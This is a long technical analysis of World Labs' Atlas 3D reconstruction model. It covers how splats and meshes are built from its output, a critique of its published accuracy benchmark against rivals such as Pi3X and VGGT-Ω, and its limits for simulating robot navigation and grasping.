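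Take a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a cupboard handle that appears 200 pixels to the right of the image centre, at the same height as the centre. If the depth map gives four metres, then relative to the camera the handle is

$$4 \times \frac{200}{1000} = 0.8 \text{ metres}$$

to the right and 4 metres ahead. If the camera faces north, the handle is 4 metres north and 0.8 metres east of it. If the camera faces east, the same numbers put the handle 4 metres east and 0.8 metres south.

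If the predicted depth is 5% too large, at 4.2 metres, the sideways distance becomes $4.2 \times 0.2 = 0.84$ metres. The reconstructed handle is then 4 centimetres too far to the side and 20 centimetres too far back, which is enough for a gripper to miss it.

A point placed at the wrong depth still looks correct from the original camera pose, because it lies on the same line of sight as the right point. The error shows only from the side, so a reconstruction can look perfect from positions near the input photos and still have poor geometry.

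Depth maps can also disagree with each other. If a second photo from the same distance gives a depth 5% too small, the handle appears at 3.8 metres as well as at 4.2, and the cupboard has two fronts 40 centimetres apart. Atlas predicts its depth maps from a shared context, which should help keep them consistent. Errors in the camera pose have a similar effect. A one-degree error in the camera's direction moves a point four metres away by about 7 centimetres.

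The same formula can help to find the invented parts. For any point $X$ in the finished scene, software can compute

$$R^{\top}(X - t)$$

which gives the point's position relative to one of the input cameras. From that it can work out which pixel the point should land on and how far ahead of the camera it is, then compare that distance with the depth map for the photo:

- If the two distances match, the photo shows this surface.
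- If the point is farther away than the depth map indicates, something in the photo hides it.
- If the point is nearer, the camera saw straight through the place where it is supposed to be, so the scene contradicts the photo.
- If the point falls outside the frame, the photo has no information about it.

After repeating this for every photo, the team can colour in all the points that no photo shows. These would include the floor behind the kitchen island and the far side of the cottage roof. However, the test has to allow for errors in the depth maps. At four metres, a 5% allowance is 20 centimetres, so an invented bowl just in front of a wall could be counted as part of the wall. A phone or robot with a depth sensor would allow a smaller margin.

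### How a computer draws splats

The gaps in a point cloud are wider on surfaces that the camera sees at a shallower angle. With the camera in the example, neighbouring pixels land 4 millimetres apart on a surface that faces the camera from four metres away. On a countertop that the camera sees at an angle of 10 degrees, the gaps between rows of points grow to more than 2 centimetres, and splats have to cover them.

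Atlas turns its point cloud into splats itself. On 30 October, World Labs also opened a separate service for developers, still in beta, that turns colour images with camera poses and depth into splats for $5 a run. A team with a depth camera could presumably give this service measured depths instead of predicted ones.

World Labs' *Streaming 3DGS worlds on the web* (2026) explains how Spark, the company's free program, draws splats in a web browser. Each splat is an ellipsoid with a centre, a length along each of its three axes, a rotation, an opacity and a colour. For every new viewpoint, Spark sorts the splats from farthest to nearest, flattens each one into an ellipse on the screen and paints the ellipses over one another in that order.

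The edge of a splat is soft because its opacity fades away from the centre. At a screen position $p$ the opacity is

$$\alpha(p) = o \, \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(p-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(p-\mu)\right)$$

where $o$ is the splat's own opacity, $\mu$ is the centre of the ellipse and $\Sigma$ describes its size, shape and tilt. The program then mixes the splat's colour $c$ with the colour $C$ already on the screen:

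$$C_{\text{new}} = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)\,C$$

Say a red mug stands in front of a white wall. One red splat with $\alpha = 0.7$ makes a pixel 70% red and 30% white. A second red splat in front of it, also at 0.7, brings the red to 91%. After a few more, the mug looks solid.

World Labs says most consumer devices can draw one to five million splats at interactive speed, while scans often have tens of millions. A file of ten million splats can be as large as 2.3 gigabytes in the uncompressed PLY format and about a tenth of that in SPZ, which stores the numbers less precisely. Viewfinder exports both formats.

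### Why splats give a robot nothing to touch

The mug in this example has no definite surface. It looks solid because several soft shapes overlap along the camera's line of sight, but each shape fades out gradually, with no edge to mark where the mug begins. A physics engine needs the exact point where the gripper meets the mug and the direction the surface faces there.

Software could treat everything past a chosen opacity cut-off as solid, but the position of the surface then depends on the cut-off. For example, if a line runs into three splats, 2 centimetres apart, with opacities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the combined opacity is 0.3 after the first, 0.58 after the second and 0.83 after the third. With a cut-off of 0.5 the surface is at the second splat, and with a cut-off of 0.8 it is at the third, 2 centimetres deeper. This difference wouldn't matter to someone looking at the picture, but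 it might make a gripper miss a mug handle.

World Labs' *Splat Raycasting for Robot Locomotion* describes a simulated robot, built by the developer Ruben Fro, that walks through splat scenes without a mesh. Fro's software casts rays and uses the position, size and opacity of the splats they hit to estimate where the robot can step and how steep the ground is. This lets the robot climb and cross uneven surfaces. So, at least in this demonstration, splats contain enough information for a custom program to find footholds. But standard physics engines are designed for solid shapes, and grasping an object requires more precision than taking a step.

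Game developers have the same problem. In johnsutor's thread, one participant called Atlas "completely useless" for laying out game levels because it produced splats and no collisions. Another replied that programs for converting splats to meshes already existed and that World Labs could add one, which it did ten weeks later.

### What Splats to Mesh adds

World Labs released Splats to Mesh with the public version of Atlas in November. It converts a splat scene into triangles with definite positions, so a physics engine can calculate whether a gripper has hit one. Zhang reports that the output is a GLB file, a common 3D format, which includes the surface colours and loads directly into a game engine. World Labs doesn't explain the method on its home page.

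Other programs show how such a conversion can work. ComfyUI's *SplatToMesh* describes a tool that divides the space into a grid and calculates how dense the splats are at each point. It then wraps a surface around everything above a chosen density and smooths the result. As with the cut-off in the mug example, a low value makes objects too fat, and a high one can remove thin parts such as the handle. PlayCanvas' *Collision Mesh Generation* describes a method specifically for collisions. It first removes stray splats that float away from the main scene, then turns the rest into small cubes, optionally fills and carves the result, and builds the triangles. With cubes 5 centimetres wide, this method would probably lose a 1-centimetre gap beside a drawer.

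The documentation for Marble gives the best indication of what can go wrong. World Labs' *Mesh export* warns that meshes may have holes, uneven geometry and floating blobs, mostly in thin or complicated structures, transparent or reflective surfaces, and areas that the input photos covered poorly. Most kitchens have all of these, with their taps, wine glasses and steel fridges. Like the Atlas tool, Marble makes its meshes from splats, so the Atlas tool probably shares at least some of these problems. Five days after the release, Foroudian noted that World Labs had not fully disclosed the quality of the exported meshes, and recommended the product mainly for early-stage work.

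Besides the collision mesh, Marble offered a detailed mesh for editing, according to *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, an article about its launch. World Labs lists 100,000 to 200,000 triangles for a collision mesh and roughly 600,000 or a million for the detailed versions, which take up to an hour to generate. The company warns against using the collision mesh for pictures. The distinction matters for Marble's users, who will have to move to Atlas because World Labs will shut Marble down on 8 January 2027.

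The textured mesh Zhang describes sounds closer to Marble's detailed mesh. Neither Zhang nor the World Labs home page mentions a separate collision mesh for Atlas. A robotics team can load a detailed mesh into a physics engine, but calculating contacts with so many triangles is slow, and small bumps in the surface can make a simulated mug rattle or tip over. The team would probably want to simplify the mesh first.

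It could also make the collision shapes by hand. World Labs' *Collider Builder* presents a browser tool by Ian Curtis, of the company's product team. The user draws boxes, spheres and cylinders inside a splat scene and exports them as a GLB file. In a kitchen, one box could stand in for the counter and another for the fridge. This takes some work, but the person drawing the boxes can check each one against the photos and leave out anything Atlas made up.

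An automatic conversion has no such check. If Atlas invented the floor behind the island, that floor is as solid in the mesh as the floor in the photos. A mesh of the whole kitchen may also be a single piece, with the mug fused to the counter and the cupboard door to its frame. That is fine for a robot that only needs to avoid bumping into things, but a robot that puts mugs away needs the mug to be a separate object and the door to open.

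## How accurate the reconstructions are

Errors in Atlas's 3D points carry over into whatever a team builds from them. If the points put a kitchen wall 8 centimetres too far back, the splats and the mesh will probably have it there too. World Labs published one benchmark of these errors, in its launch post. Atlas beat five specialist models on average.

### The test and its error measure

In each trial, World Labs gave a model a set of images with their camera poses, and the model predicted a 3D point for every pixel. The images came from well-known research datasets that also record the true distances, so World Labs could check each predicted point against the real surface.

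The error measure is absolute relative error, or AbsRel. World Labs printed no formula, but the usual one is

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert \hat{X}_i - X_i \rVert}{\lVert X_i \rVert}$$

where $X_i$ is the true position of a point relative to the camera, $\hat{X}_i$ is the predicted position and $N$ is the number of pixels with a known distance. Each term divides the size of the miss by the distance to the surface. A miss of 3 centimetres at one metre therefore counts the same as a miss of 30 centimetres at ten metres.

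The chart multiplies these errors by 1,000, so Atlas's average score of 25.3 means an error of 2.53% of the distance. For a cupboard three metres away, that is about 7.6 centimetres.

When a model outputs a depth map and the test supplies the camera pose, a point can only be wrong along its line of sight, so AbsRel is the relative error in depth.

An average error of 2.5% can describe very different reconstructions. If every surface is 2.5% too far away, the room is slightly too big but still usable. But if 95% of the points are off by 1% and the other 5% by 31%, then at three metres most points are off by 3 centimetres and one in twenty by more than 90. These large errors tend to occur along the edges of objects, where a model can blend foreground and background and leave points hanging in mid-air. World Labs gave no medians or worst cases, so the chart is consistent with either reconstruction.

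### The scores

World Labs picked recent open-source models that specialise in reconstruction. On every dataset, the best rival score belongs to either Pi3X or VGGT-Ω.

Pi3X is an extended version of the model Pi3. It treats the photos as an unordered set, so the result doesn't depend on which photo comes first. It also accepts camera poses as an optional input.

In May, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented the other model, which comes from Oxford and Meta. It predicts camera poses and depth maps in a single pass, without Atlas's step-by-step noise removal. Its developers first trained it on scenes with known geometry. The conference version of the paper describes a further stage that used 18 million videos with no depth labels. Two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, received the same frames, ordered and altered differently. The student learned to match the teacher's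 predictions, while the teacher's parameters were a slowly changing running average of the student's.

The table below shows AbsRel × 1,000, where lower is better. The last column gives the lowest score among the remaining three models, which averaged 34.7, 39.3 and 47.7.

| Dataset | Contents | Atlas | Pi3X | VGGT-Ω | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTU | Small objects on a table | 8.6 | 11.1 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
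| ETH3D | Laser-scanned rooms and outdoor sites | 9.3 | 18.7 | 11.4 | 23.8 |
| KITTI | Streets, from a moving car | 60.0 | 60.2 | 101.4 | 74.8 |
| NRGBD | Computer-made rooms | 6.5 | 13.3 | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| 7-Scenes | Indoor scenes, from a handheld depth camera | 37.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 | 44.4 |
| Tanks and Temples | Large objects and buildings | 42.4 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 |
| ScanNet | Rooms, from a handheld depth camera | 12.4 | 15.7 | 36.6 | 17.4 |
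| Average | | 25.3 | 28.7 | 36.4 | 34.7 |

Atlas has the lowest error on six of the seven datasets, though its lead over Pi3X on KITTI is too small to be meaningful. VGGT-Ω has the lowest error on the seventh, Tanks and Temples, where Atlas and Pi3X tie. At a distance of three metres, the average errors of Atlas and Pi3X differ by about one centimetre.

### What drives the averages

The overall score makes Atlas's lead over Pi3X look smaller than it is on four of the seven datasets. The score is a plain average across datasets, so those with large errors affect it most. KITTI, 7-Scenes and Tanks and Temples make up 79% of Atlas's total, and Atlas and Pi3X are nearly level on all three. Atlas's error is about a fifth lower than Pi3X's on DTU and ScanNet, and about half as large on ETH3D and NRGBD.

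VGGT-Ω averages 36.4 overall, but KITTI and ScanNet account for 84% of its total gap to Atlas. Without those two, it averages 23.4, which is better than Pi3X's 25.0 and not far behind Atlas's 20.9. The overall average is therefore a misleading measure of how much weaker VGGT-Ω is. It is close to Atlas on tabletop objects and laser-scanned sites but far behind on KITTI's street scenes and ScanNet's rooms.

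Atlas still leads if you drop any single dataset. Choosing the better of Pi3X and VGGT-Ω for each dataset would give an average of 26.7, which is still worse than Atlas's. I think it's fair to say that Atlas outperforms these models on World Labs' test, though World Labs gave no error bars.

KITTI is hard for every model, partly because a car mostly drives straight ahead. For a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a lamp post 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side shifts by 23 pixels in the image if the camera moves one metre sideways, but by only about 2.4 pixels if it moves one metre forward. The smaller shift gives a model much less information about the post's distance. Atlas's error of 6% would put the post 1.8 metres out of place.

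The reference distances can also be wrong. *OmniVGGT* (2026), a paper on a related model, attributes poor relative scores on ScanNet mainly to noise in the dataset's depth measurements, in which walls and floors aren't smooth. If the reference is off by 1%, a perfect reconstruction scores about 10. Noise can't explain VGGT-Ω's 36.6 on ScanNet, though, because Atlas scored 12.4 against the same kind of reference. It may matter more on 7-Scenes, where all six models score between 37.8 and 50.8. On NRGBD, where the reference distances are computer-generated and exact, the worst model has three times the error of the best. If noise limits how low the 7-Scenes scores can go, some of Atlas's measured error there comes from the depth camera.

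### Scale, poses and the number of photos

World Labs reran all five rivals itself under what it calls a "common and fair evaluation protocol", but it described little of that protocol in the post. The biggest gap concerns size. Before scoring, researchers often multiply all of a model's points by whichever single number $s$ makes them fit the truth best:

$$\min_s \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert s\hat{X}_i - X_i \rVert}{\lVert X_i \rVert}$$

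If a model reproduces a kitchen perfectly but 5% too small, this step changes its score from 50, twice Atlas's average, to 0.

World Labs almost certainly rescaled at least some of the results. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) reports in its supplement that the model was trained on scenes scaled so that the average distance to a point was 1. For a kitchen where that distance is three metres, the raw output would be wrong by about two thirds and would score above 600. VGGT-Ω's actual scores are far lower. If the common protocol also rescaled Atlas's points, its score of 25.3 measures how well Atlas reconstructs the shape of a room and leaves out any error in the room's size.

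The score also depends on how many numbers the evaluators fit. Fitting one number for the whole scene leaves disagreements between photos in the score, while fitting a separate number for each photo would remove many of them, including those that make a cupboard appear to have two fronts.

World Labs wrote that Atlas receives the camera poses in each trial, which may make the comparison with VGGT-Ω unfair, because VGGT-Ω has no input for them. Poses give the distances between the photos, which fixes the size of the room and removes one source of error. In the sample code on VGGT-Ω's project page, Facebook Research's *vggt-omega* (2026), the user supplies only images and the model estimates the cameras itself. World Labs didn't specify in its launch post whether it scored VGGT-Ω with those estimated poses, a harder task than Atlas had, or placed VGGT-Ω's depth maps using the true poses after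 matching their scale. The comparison with Pi3X is probably fairer, provided World Labs turned on that model's option to accept poses. In the camera-control test, Atlas also received exact camera paths, while its rivals received only text.

The post describes the inputs only as "sparse", so a trial could have used two images or twenty. The models might rank differently with more photos. VGGT-Ω can process 100 frames with about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory and 500 with about 43, according to Facebook Research. A single data-centre chip can have that much memory. Someone with 300 photos of a kitchen can't tell from World Labs' chart whether Atlas would still be the better choice.

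### The contamination notice for VGGT-Ω

In August 2026, shortly before the Atlas launch, VGGT-Ω's developers posted a notice in the model's code repository about benchmark contamination, which happens when material from a test gets into a model's training data. The model can then score well partly because it was trained on the answers.

The notice is no longer there. On 8 September, a week after World Labs published its chart, the developers released their training code and a new checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) from another training run. They wrote that this would "address a potential concern with the original checkpoint" and that future comparisons should use the new one. The Facebook Research page still recommends the May version for everyday photos but now marks it "no benchmarking". On 10 September, the developers released lists of the sequences they used from eight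 training datasets, so outsiders can look for overlaps with a test.

World Labs must have tested a version from before the retraining, so VGGT-Ω's column in the chart is out of date. Contamination normally inflates a model's scores. If it affected any of the seven datasets, Atlas's true lead over VGGT-Ω there is larger than the chart suggests, and VGGT-Ω's win on Tanks and Temples could be partly an artefact. But the current page doesn't name the affected benchmarks and describes contamination only as a "potential concern". The tests would have to be rerun to see how the new checkpoint compares, because it also comes from a separate training run and works at a lower image resolution (416 instead of 512), which could change its scores regardless of contamination.

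None of this affects Atlas's lead over Pi3X, its closest rival on average. But Atlas may have the same problem, because all seven datasets have been public for years and its undisclosed training data could include some of the test scenes. Nobody outside World Labs can check this, whereas VGGT-Ω's developers published enough for others to check their model.

### What the error means for a doorway and a mug

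On the indoor datasets, Atlas's error at three metres ranges from 2 centimetres (NRGBD) to 11 (7-Scenes), with ScanNet at 3.7. These results are a better guide to a kitchen than the 7.6-centimetre average over all seven datasets, which include streets and temples. The average falls within the indoor range, though, so it is good enough for a rough calculation.

A delivery robot 60 centimetres wide would have 10 centimetres to spare on each side of an 80-centimetre doorway. If the camera faced the doorway from three metres away, the error would be almost harmless, because it moves the sides of the frame nearer or farther but barely sideways. The reconstructed opening would be too wide or too narrow by about 2 centimetres at most.

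If the camera looked along the wall instead, with the near side of the frame 3 metres away and the far side 3.8, depth errors would directly affect the measured width. A 2.5% error is 7.6 centimetres at the near side and 9.6 at the far side. If those errors are in opposite directions, the 80-centimetre doorway could measure anywhere from 63 to 97 centimetres. The simulated robot might then refuse a doorway it could easily fit through, or try to drive through one that is too narrow. Neighbouring points often share the same error, which would leave the width roughly correct, but AbsRel doesn't show whether they do. Taking the photo straight on reduces this risk.

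Grasping needs much finer accuracy. A gripper finger 2 centimetres wide that has to enter a 3-centimetre gap in a mug's handle has 5 millimetres to spare on each side. On DTU, the dataset closest to this situation, Atlas's error is 0.86%, or about 5 millimetres at a distance of 60 centimetres. A typical error would therefore use up the whole margin, even with close-up photos and exact poses. A reconstruction from a photo of the whole kitchen, taken from three metres away, would be far too inaccurate for this grasp. A robot that watches its own gripper can correct for a mug in slightly the wrong place, but not for a simulated handle that has the wrong shape.

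These calculations also assume perfect camera poses, as in the benchmark. If software has to estimate the poses, a one-degree error in a camera's direction corresponds to an error of about 17 on the chart's scale, or two thirds of Atlas's average error. Pose software is usually much more accurate than that when photos overlap heavily, but it has less information to work with when there are three or four photos that barely overlap, the case World Labs advertises.

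The test also leaves out everything the photos don't show, because World Labs scored one 3D point per input pixel. The score applies to Atlas's depth-only mode, not to the surfaces Atlas invents or the later conversion to splats and meshes.

World Labs could use the same datasets to measure the accuracy of the surfaces Atlas invents. It could give Atlas only three of the photos of a laser-scanned room, then score just the surfaces those photos don't show. The error would certainly be larger, but robotics teams would learn how often there is a real floor where Atlas invents one.

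### Evidence from outside World Labs

No outside group appears to have published a measurement of Atlas's reconstruction error as of early December 2026, about three weeks after the public release. Anyone can now measure it by running Atlas on photos of a place with known dimensions. A result from ordinary photos would also include errors in the camera poses, so it wouldn't be directly comparable with 25.3, but it would be more useful to most users.

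Independent work on similar models suggests that average accuracy may not hold in a new place. *Towards Reconstructing Geographically Diverse Architecture with 3D Foundation Models* (Averbuch-Elor, 2026) introduced ArchWorld, a benchmark of architectural landmarks from many parts of the world. Photo collections of landmarks remain "highly challenging" for models that reconstruct a scene in a single pass, and the error varies by region. Gaps in the training data explain only part of this variation. Some regions have larger sites, architectural features that the models handle badly, or more distracting backgrounds. Atlas works in several steps and may behave differently, but its success with Stanford's Main Quad is little evidence of how well it would reconstruct a temple in Kyoto.

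A robotics team would ideally get an error estimate for its own room. Many reconstruction models output a confidence value for each pixel, and Cremers (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction*, checked these values for seven models on thirteen datasets. The audit doesn't cover Atlas because it appeared two days before Atlas launched. It found that pixels with lower confidence tend to have larger errors, but that the models underestimate the size of those errors. In the median case the estimate was off by a factor of 2.4, so an estimated error of 3 centimetres could really be about 7. The estimates were further off where the models were more confident.

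A simple correction formula with two constants, fitted on other datasets, reduced the factor from 2.4 to 1.35. Refitting it on a few measured scenes from the target dataset reduced the factor to 1.12. Every correction Cremers tried was nearly right on average but missed a five-point tolerance on two thirds of the new scenes. The audit attributes these misses to the models' unreliable estimates of scale from one prediction to the next.

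World Labs doesn't list a confidence map among Atlas's outputs, so an Atlas user has even less information about accuracy than a user of these models. A team could instead measure a dozen lengths around the kitchen with a tape measure, not just the doorway, and compare them with the reconstruction. The spread of the errors gives a rough idea of how much clearance the robot needs.

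## Simulating what a moving robot's cameras see

A mobile robot navigates largely by what its cameras show. To test one in a simulated copy of a real kitchen, software has to render a new image from the robot's position each time it moves. Atlas can generate an image for any camera pose, so simulating these camera views is probably the robot use that suits it best.

### Two large spaces, 24 frames each

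World Labs filmed two large environments with a phone and gave Atlas 24 frames from each video. World Labs then simulated different kinds of robots on different paths, and Atlas generated what cameras on the robots' bodies would see. According to the launch post, Atlas produces depth as well as colour, so it can also simulate a depth camera.

A two-minute phone video at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames, and Atlas would get 24 of them, or one in 150. The company gave no dimensions for the two spaces, but if the person filming walked 60 metres, the chosen frames would be about 2.5 metres apart.

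World Labs could have tested Atlas on the leftover frames by using software to work out each frame's camera pose, having Atlas generate an image at that pose, and comparing the image with the real frame. Researchers routinely test new views this way. The launch post includes no such comparison for the robot demonstration and gives no accuracy figure for the simulated sensor readings, although SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs debuts Atlas* (2026) called the readings "highly precise".

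World Labs went further in its X thread *Introducing Atlas* (2026), writing that Atlas generates the data "any robot's sensors would observe on any trajectory". Two environments can't establish that, and camera height alone is a reason for doubt. A person usually holds a phone at about 1.5 metres and films tables from above, while a small delivery robot with a camera 30 centimetres off the floor constantly sees their undersides. Frames filmed from above a tabletop don't show its underside, so Atlas has to invent it, however many such frames it gets. Filming a second pass at the robot's height would help a lot.

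Real depth cameras often get no reading from a window or a polished steel fridge, which leaves a hole in the depth map, and their errors usually grow with distance. World Labs doesn't say in the post that Atlas can imitate a particular sensor's faults. If Atlas's depth maps have no holes, a policy trained on them gets an easier task than the real robot will face, and it may later mistake a hole for open space. Developers can add the holes and noise themselves.

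### The loop a navigation test needs

A simulated navigation test repeats the same few steps, perhaps ten times per simulated second:

1. The policy receives the latest image and outputs an action, such as driving forward at half a metre per second while turning slightly left.
2. A physics engine moves the robot for a tenth of a second and checks whether it has hit anything.
3. Software calculates the new pose of the robot's camera.
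4. A renderer draws the image from that pose.
5. The image goes back to the policy.

In symbols, let $o_t$ be the image at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $s_t$ the robot's pose and $c_t$ the camera's pose. Then

$$a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = s_{t+1} M, \qquad o_{t+1} = g(c_{t+1})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $f$ is the physics engine and $g$ is the renderer. The matrix $M$ describes how the camera sits on the robot. If the camera is 20 centimetres in front of the robot's centre and the robot turns on the spot from north to east, the camera moves from 20 centimetres north of the centre to 20 centimetres east of it. The next image has to show that small shift as well as the turn.

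World Labs showed Atlas in the role of $g$. The table compares the whole loop with what the launch post describes.

| Step | In the navigation demonstration |
|---|---|
| Build the space from photos | Atlas, from 24 frames |
| Choose an action from the latest image | No policy mentioned |
| Move the robot and check for collisions | No physics engine or collision check mentioned |
| Draw the view from the robot's camera | Atlas |
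| Return the image to a policy | Not mentioned |

World Labs may not have used a policy to steer the robots. The post's phrase, "different kinds of robots navigating different paths", would also fit paths that someone drew in advance while Atlas supplied the views. World Labs reported no success rate, collision count or other evidence of a policy.

A test on a fixed path can miss mistakes that would make the robot crash. Suppose a policy steers 3 degrees too far to the left. In a full loop, where the policy's output moves the robot, the robot drifts about 5 centimetres for every metre it drives. After four metres it is 21 centimetres off course, enough for a 60-centimetre-wide robot to hit the frame of an 80-centimetre doorway. A good policy would correct its course as the doorway slid to one side of the image. On a fixed path the doorway stays in the middle of the image whatever the policy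 outputs, so the developers can't tell whether the policy would have corrected its course.

Images from fixed paths come with exact camera poses and depth maps, so a developer could still use them to train a network that detects obstacles or locates the robot. If an expert driver chose the paths, the developer could also train a policy to imitate the driver.

The simulation needs a separate collision check, because a renderer will draw an image for any pose it receives, even one inside the fridge, and the image alone may not stop the robot from driving on. *Atlas用3D重建开路，世界模型进入可测量的新阶段* (2026), an opinion column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes Atlas in robot simulation as a visual renderer that outputs colour and depth, and says that developers need an outside physics engine such as MuJoCo or PhysX for collisions and motion. For a robot that only drives around, the engine mostly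 needs a model of the robot and a collision mesh of the room.

### One set of splats or a new image at every step

To simulate the robot's view, a team can use Atlas to build a splat scene once and then use ordinary software to render every image from it, or it can use Atlas to generate a new image at each step. World Labs used Atlas to generate the images in its navigation demonstration.

World Labs has already described the exported-scene route for Marble in a case study of the simulation company Lightwheel. Marble worlds go through NuRec, an Nvidia conversion tool, and into the robot simulator Isaac Sim. Lightwheel then adds objects with physical properties, robots, sensors, task definitions and evaluation hooks. These additions cover what was missing from the Atlas demonstration. According to the case study, the time needed to create environments falls from "weeks to minutes", but the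 minutes refer to making the worlds, and a team still has to set up the tasks.

Splats are much cheaper for long tests than rendering each frame with Atlas. Zhang reports that the Atlas web app charges 50 credits to render one frame and 5,000 for a complete splat scene. The two cost the same at 100 frames, which is ten seconds of driving for a robot that needs ten images per second. A one-minute rollout needs 600 frames, or 30,000 credits, and a thousand such rollouts would cost 30 million. The splat scene costs 5,000 credits however often the team uses it, plus the computing time to draw it. A large customer might pay less per frame than these web app prices, but the cost would still grow with every image.

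Splats also give the same picture from the same pose every time, which makes it easy to compare two policies. Atlas starts each image from random noise, so the parts it invents can differ between runs. One policy might meet an invented stool behind the kitchen island while another finds clear floor there, and the first would look worse by chance. Starting from the same noise wouldn't fully solve this, because the two robots take different routes and build up different contexts. It would be safer to generate the invented areas once and put those images into the context for every run.

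The stool could also cause collision problems. If the team made its collision mesh before the stool appeared, the robot could see the stool but drive straight through it. It would be worse if the mesh contained a cabinet where the image showed clear floor. The model can produce two versions of a place that no photo showed, even though World Labs wrote that "the world and the robot's view of it come from the same model".

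DoNews sees the single model as an advantage because conventional pipelines use separate systems for reconstruction and sensor images, and errors build up where the two systems meet. That seems right for small misalignments, but using a single model can also make mistakes harder to notice. If Atlas misplaces a wall, the depth images will probably agree with the mesh, so the error may go unnoticed until the robot hits the wall in the real kitchen.

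Per-frame generation should usually look better than ordinary splats far from the photographed path. Splats tend to break up into smears and holes there, which may cause a policy to fail for reasons unrelated to the real room. Atlas can keep generating sharp, plausible images, but without the smears, the developer has no visible sign that the robot has left the area the photos cover.

### What Frameboy changes

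Generating each frame was also slow at launch. A participant in johnsutor's Hacker News thread suggested that if Atlas could draw frames in real time, nobody would need to convert its output to splats. Two months later, World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) described users having to wait "tens of seconds or even multiple minutes" for an Atlas video.

Frameboy is a research preview that World Labs released on 5 November. It runs a faster variant of Atlas on graphics chips in the cloud and streams the images to a browser at up to 15 frames per second while the user steers the camera. Not every scene will reach that rate steadily, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *World Labs推出Frameboy* (2026). Frameboy offers a fixed selection of scenes, but users can explore their own in Viewfinder, which has Frameboy built in.

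The stream shows that Atlas can follow a camera path that isn't set in advance, which a navigation loop requires. At 15 frames per second, a robot driving at one metre per second moves 6.7 centimetres between images. This frame rate is enough for a policy that needs ten images per second from one camera, but not for a robot with three cameras, which would need 30 in total.

A simulation doesn't have to run in real time, though, because the physics engine can pause until the next image arrives, even if that takes a minute. Speed mainly affects how much a team can simulate and at what price. A policy that learns by trial and error may need millions of images. Ten million would take nearly eight days on one Frameboy stream at full speed. A hundred streams would finish in under two hours, but the team would have to pay for all of them.

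World Labs says Frameboy needs a powerful server and "is not cheap compared to local rendering methods", but expects the cost to fall. By contrast, it said users could move through its earlier 3D worlds in their own browsers "at zero cost". Splats are still the obvious choice for training, while Frameboy may be more useful for exploring a scene before a team commits to it, or for a small number of final tests.

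To keep invented areas stable in scenes that start from a single picture, Atlas generates extra viewpoints, which go into Frameboy's context before the user starts exploring. This is similar to the fix for the invented stool. It makes invented areas much less likely to change, though those between the viewpoints still can.

World Labs lists a robot navigating through a simulated environment among the uses of Atlas, but the post describes a person at the controls and doesn't mention a connection to a policy or a physics engine. A robotics team would have to find out whether such a connection is possible. The team would also have to find out whether the live stream includes depth, because the post mentions depth only for the frames that users build in Viewfinder. The error figures from September may not apply to Frameboy, which runs a different variant of Atlas.

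DoNews wrote in mid-September that Atlas generated the robots' colour and depth data in real time, and that one scene could yield thousands of variants with different routes, obstacles and lighting. World Labs made neither claim about the navigation demonstration, and promised such variations only for simulations in which robots handle objects.

### When something else moves

A kitchen test becomes much harder when somebody walks through the kitchen. World Labs' examples with moving subjects mostly avoid this difficulty by showing a single frozen moment. The company's engineers recorded events with three to five phones and action cameras on tripods and clamps, all carried in a backpack. Atlas then showed the moment from angles where there was no camera. Film-makers call this effect "bullet time", and DoNews notes that it used to take dozens of synchronized cameras.

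At any single moment, the phones supply three to five images with known poses, so Atlas can reconstruct a moving scene the same way it reconstructs an empty kitchen from a few photos. But the images have to show the same moment. If one phone is a thirtieth of a second late, a hand moving at three metres per second will have moved 10 centimetres from where the other phones recorded it.

In johnsutor's thread, the user modeless praised Atlas's reconstruction but noticed that time seemed to stand still whenever the camera moved. The clips always returned to a real camera's view before the action continued, so modeless suspected that Atlas was less consistent over time than in space. Johnson replied that Atlas "can handle some scene motion" but that the company plans to improve it, and gave as examples the cars in a candy version of New York and slight movement of waves near the end of the one-minute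 video. Another participant watched a clip of falling dominoes and saw some appear and disappear in mid-air.

Moving objects weaken the main advantage of Atlas's context. In a still room, an image taken from nearby is good evidence of what the next view should contain, however old the image is. But if a person is walking through the room, an image from two seconds ago shows them in the wrong place. Atlas would have to infer from the order of the frames which parts of the old image are still accurate and how far everything else has moved. This may be harder because the inputs listed in the launch post include camera poses but no separate time stamp.

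This difference can decide the result of a robot test. Suppose a robot is driving at one metre per second towards a point two metres ahead, and a person 2.8 metres to the side of that point is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. Both would reach it after two seconds, so in the real kitchen they would collide unless one of them reacted. With time frozen, the person stays still and the robot passes 2.8 metres away without having to slow down.

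Replaying a recording of the person would be an improvement, but the recording wouldn't respond to the robot. Real people stop, step aside or sometimes walk in front of a robot to see what happens. A driver who sees a delivery robot at a crossing may brake. The simulation therefore has to update each person or vehicle at every step in response to the robot, and give their positions to the physics engine. The cars in the candy city move in the picture, but the launch post describes no way to set their positions or make one of them brake. A developer would need that control to repeat a near miss with the car arriving half a second later.

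For now, a team could use Atlas for the room and add people with other software. In an exported scene, the simulator can draw an animated figure among the splats and give it a simple collision shape. With generated frames, software can use the depth map to compare the distance to the room with the distance to the figure at each pixel and show whichever is nearer, so the figure is hidden when it passes behind the kitchen island. The figure's lighting and shadows would probably not match the room's, which might affect a policy that has learned to rely on them.

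World Labs has known about this gap since at least 2025. Its post that year on RTFM, whose ideas Atlas builds on, listed dynamic worlds and user interaction with them as future extensions.

### Real robots that trained in reconstructed scenes

World Labs published no real-robot results with the navigation demonstration. Its R2S2R engine, which World Labs (2026) presented as a way to train and evaluate policies, is for robots that handle objects. But other researchers have tested whether a policy trained in a copy of a real place can work in the original.

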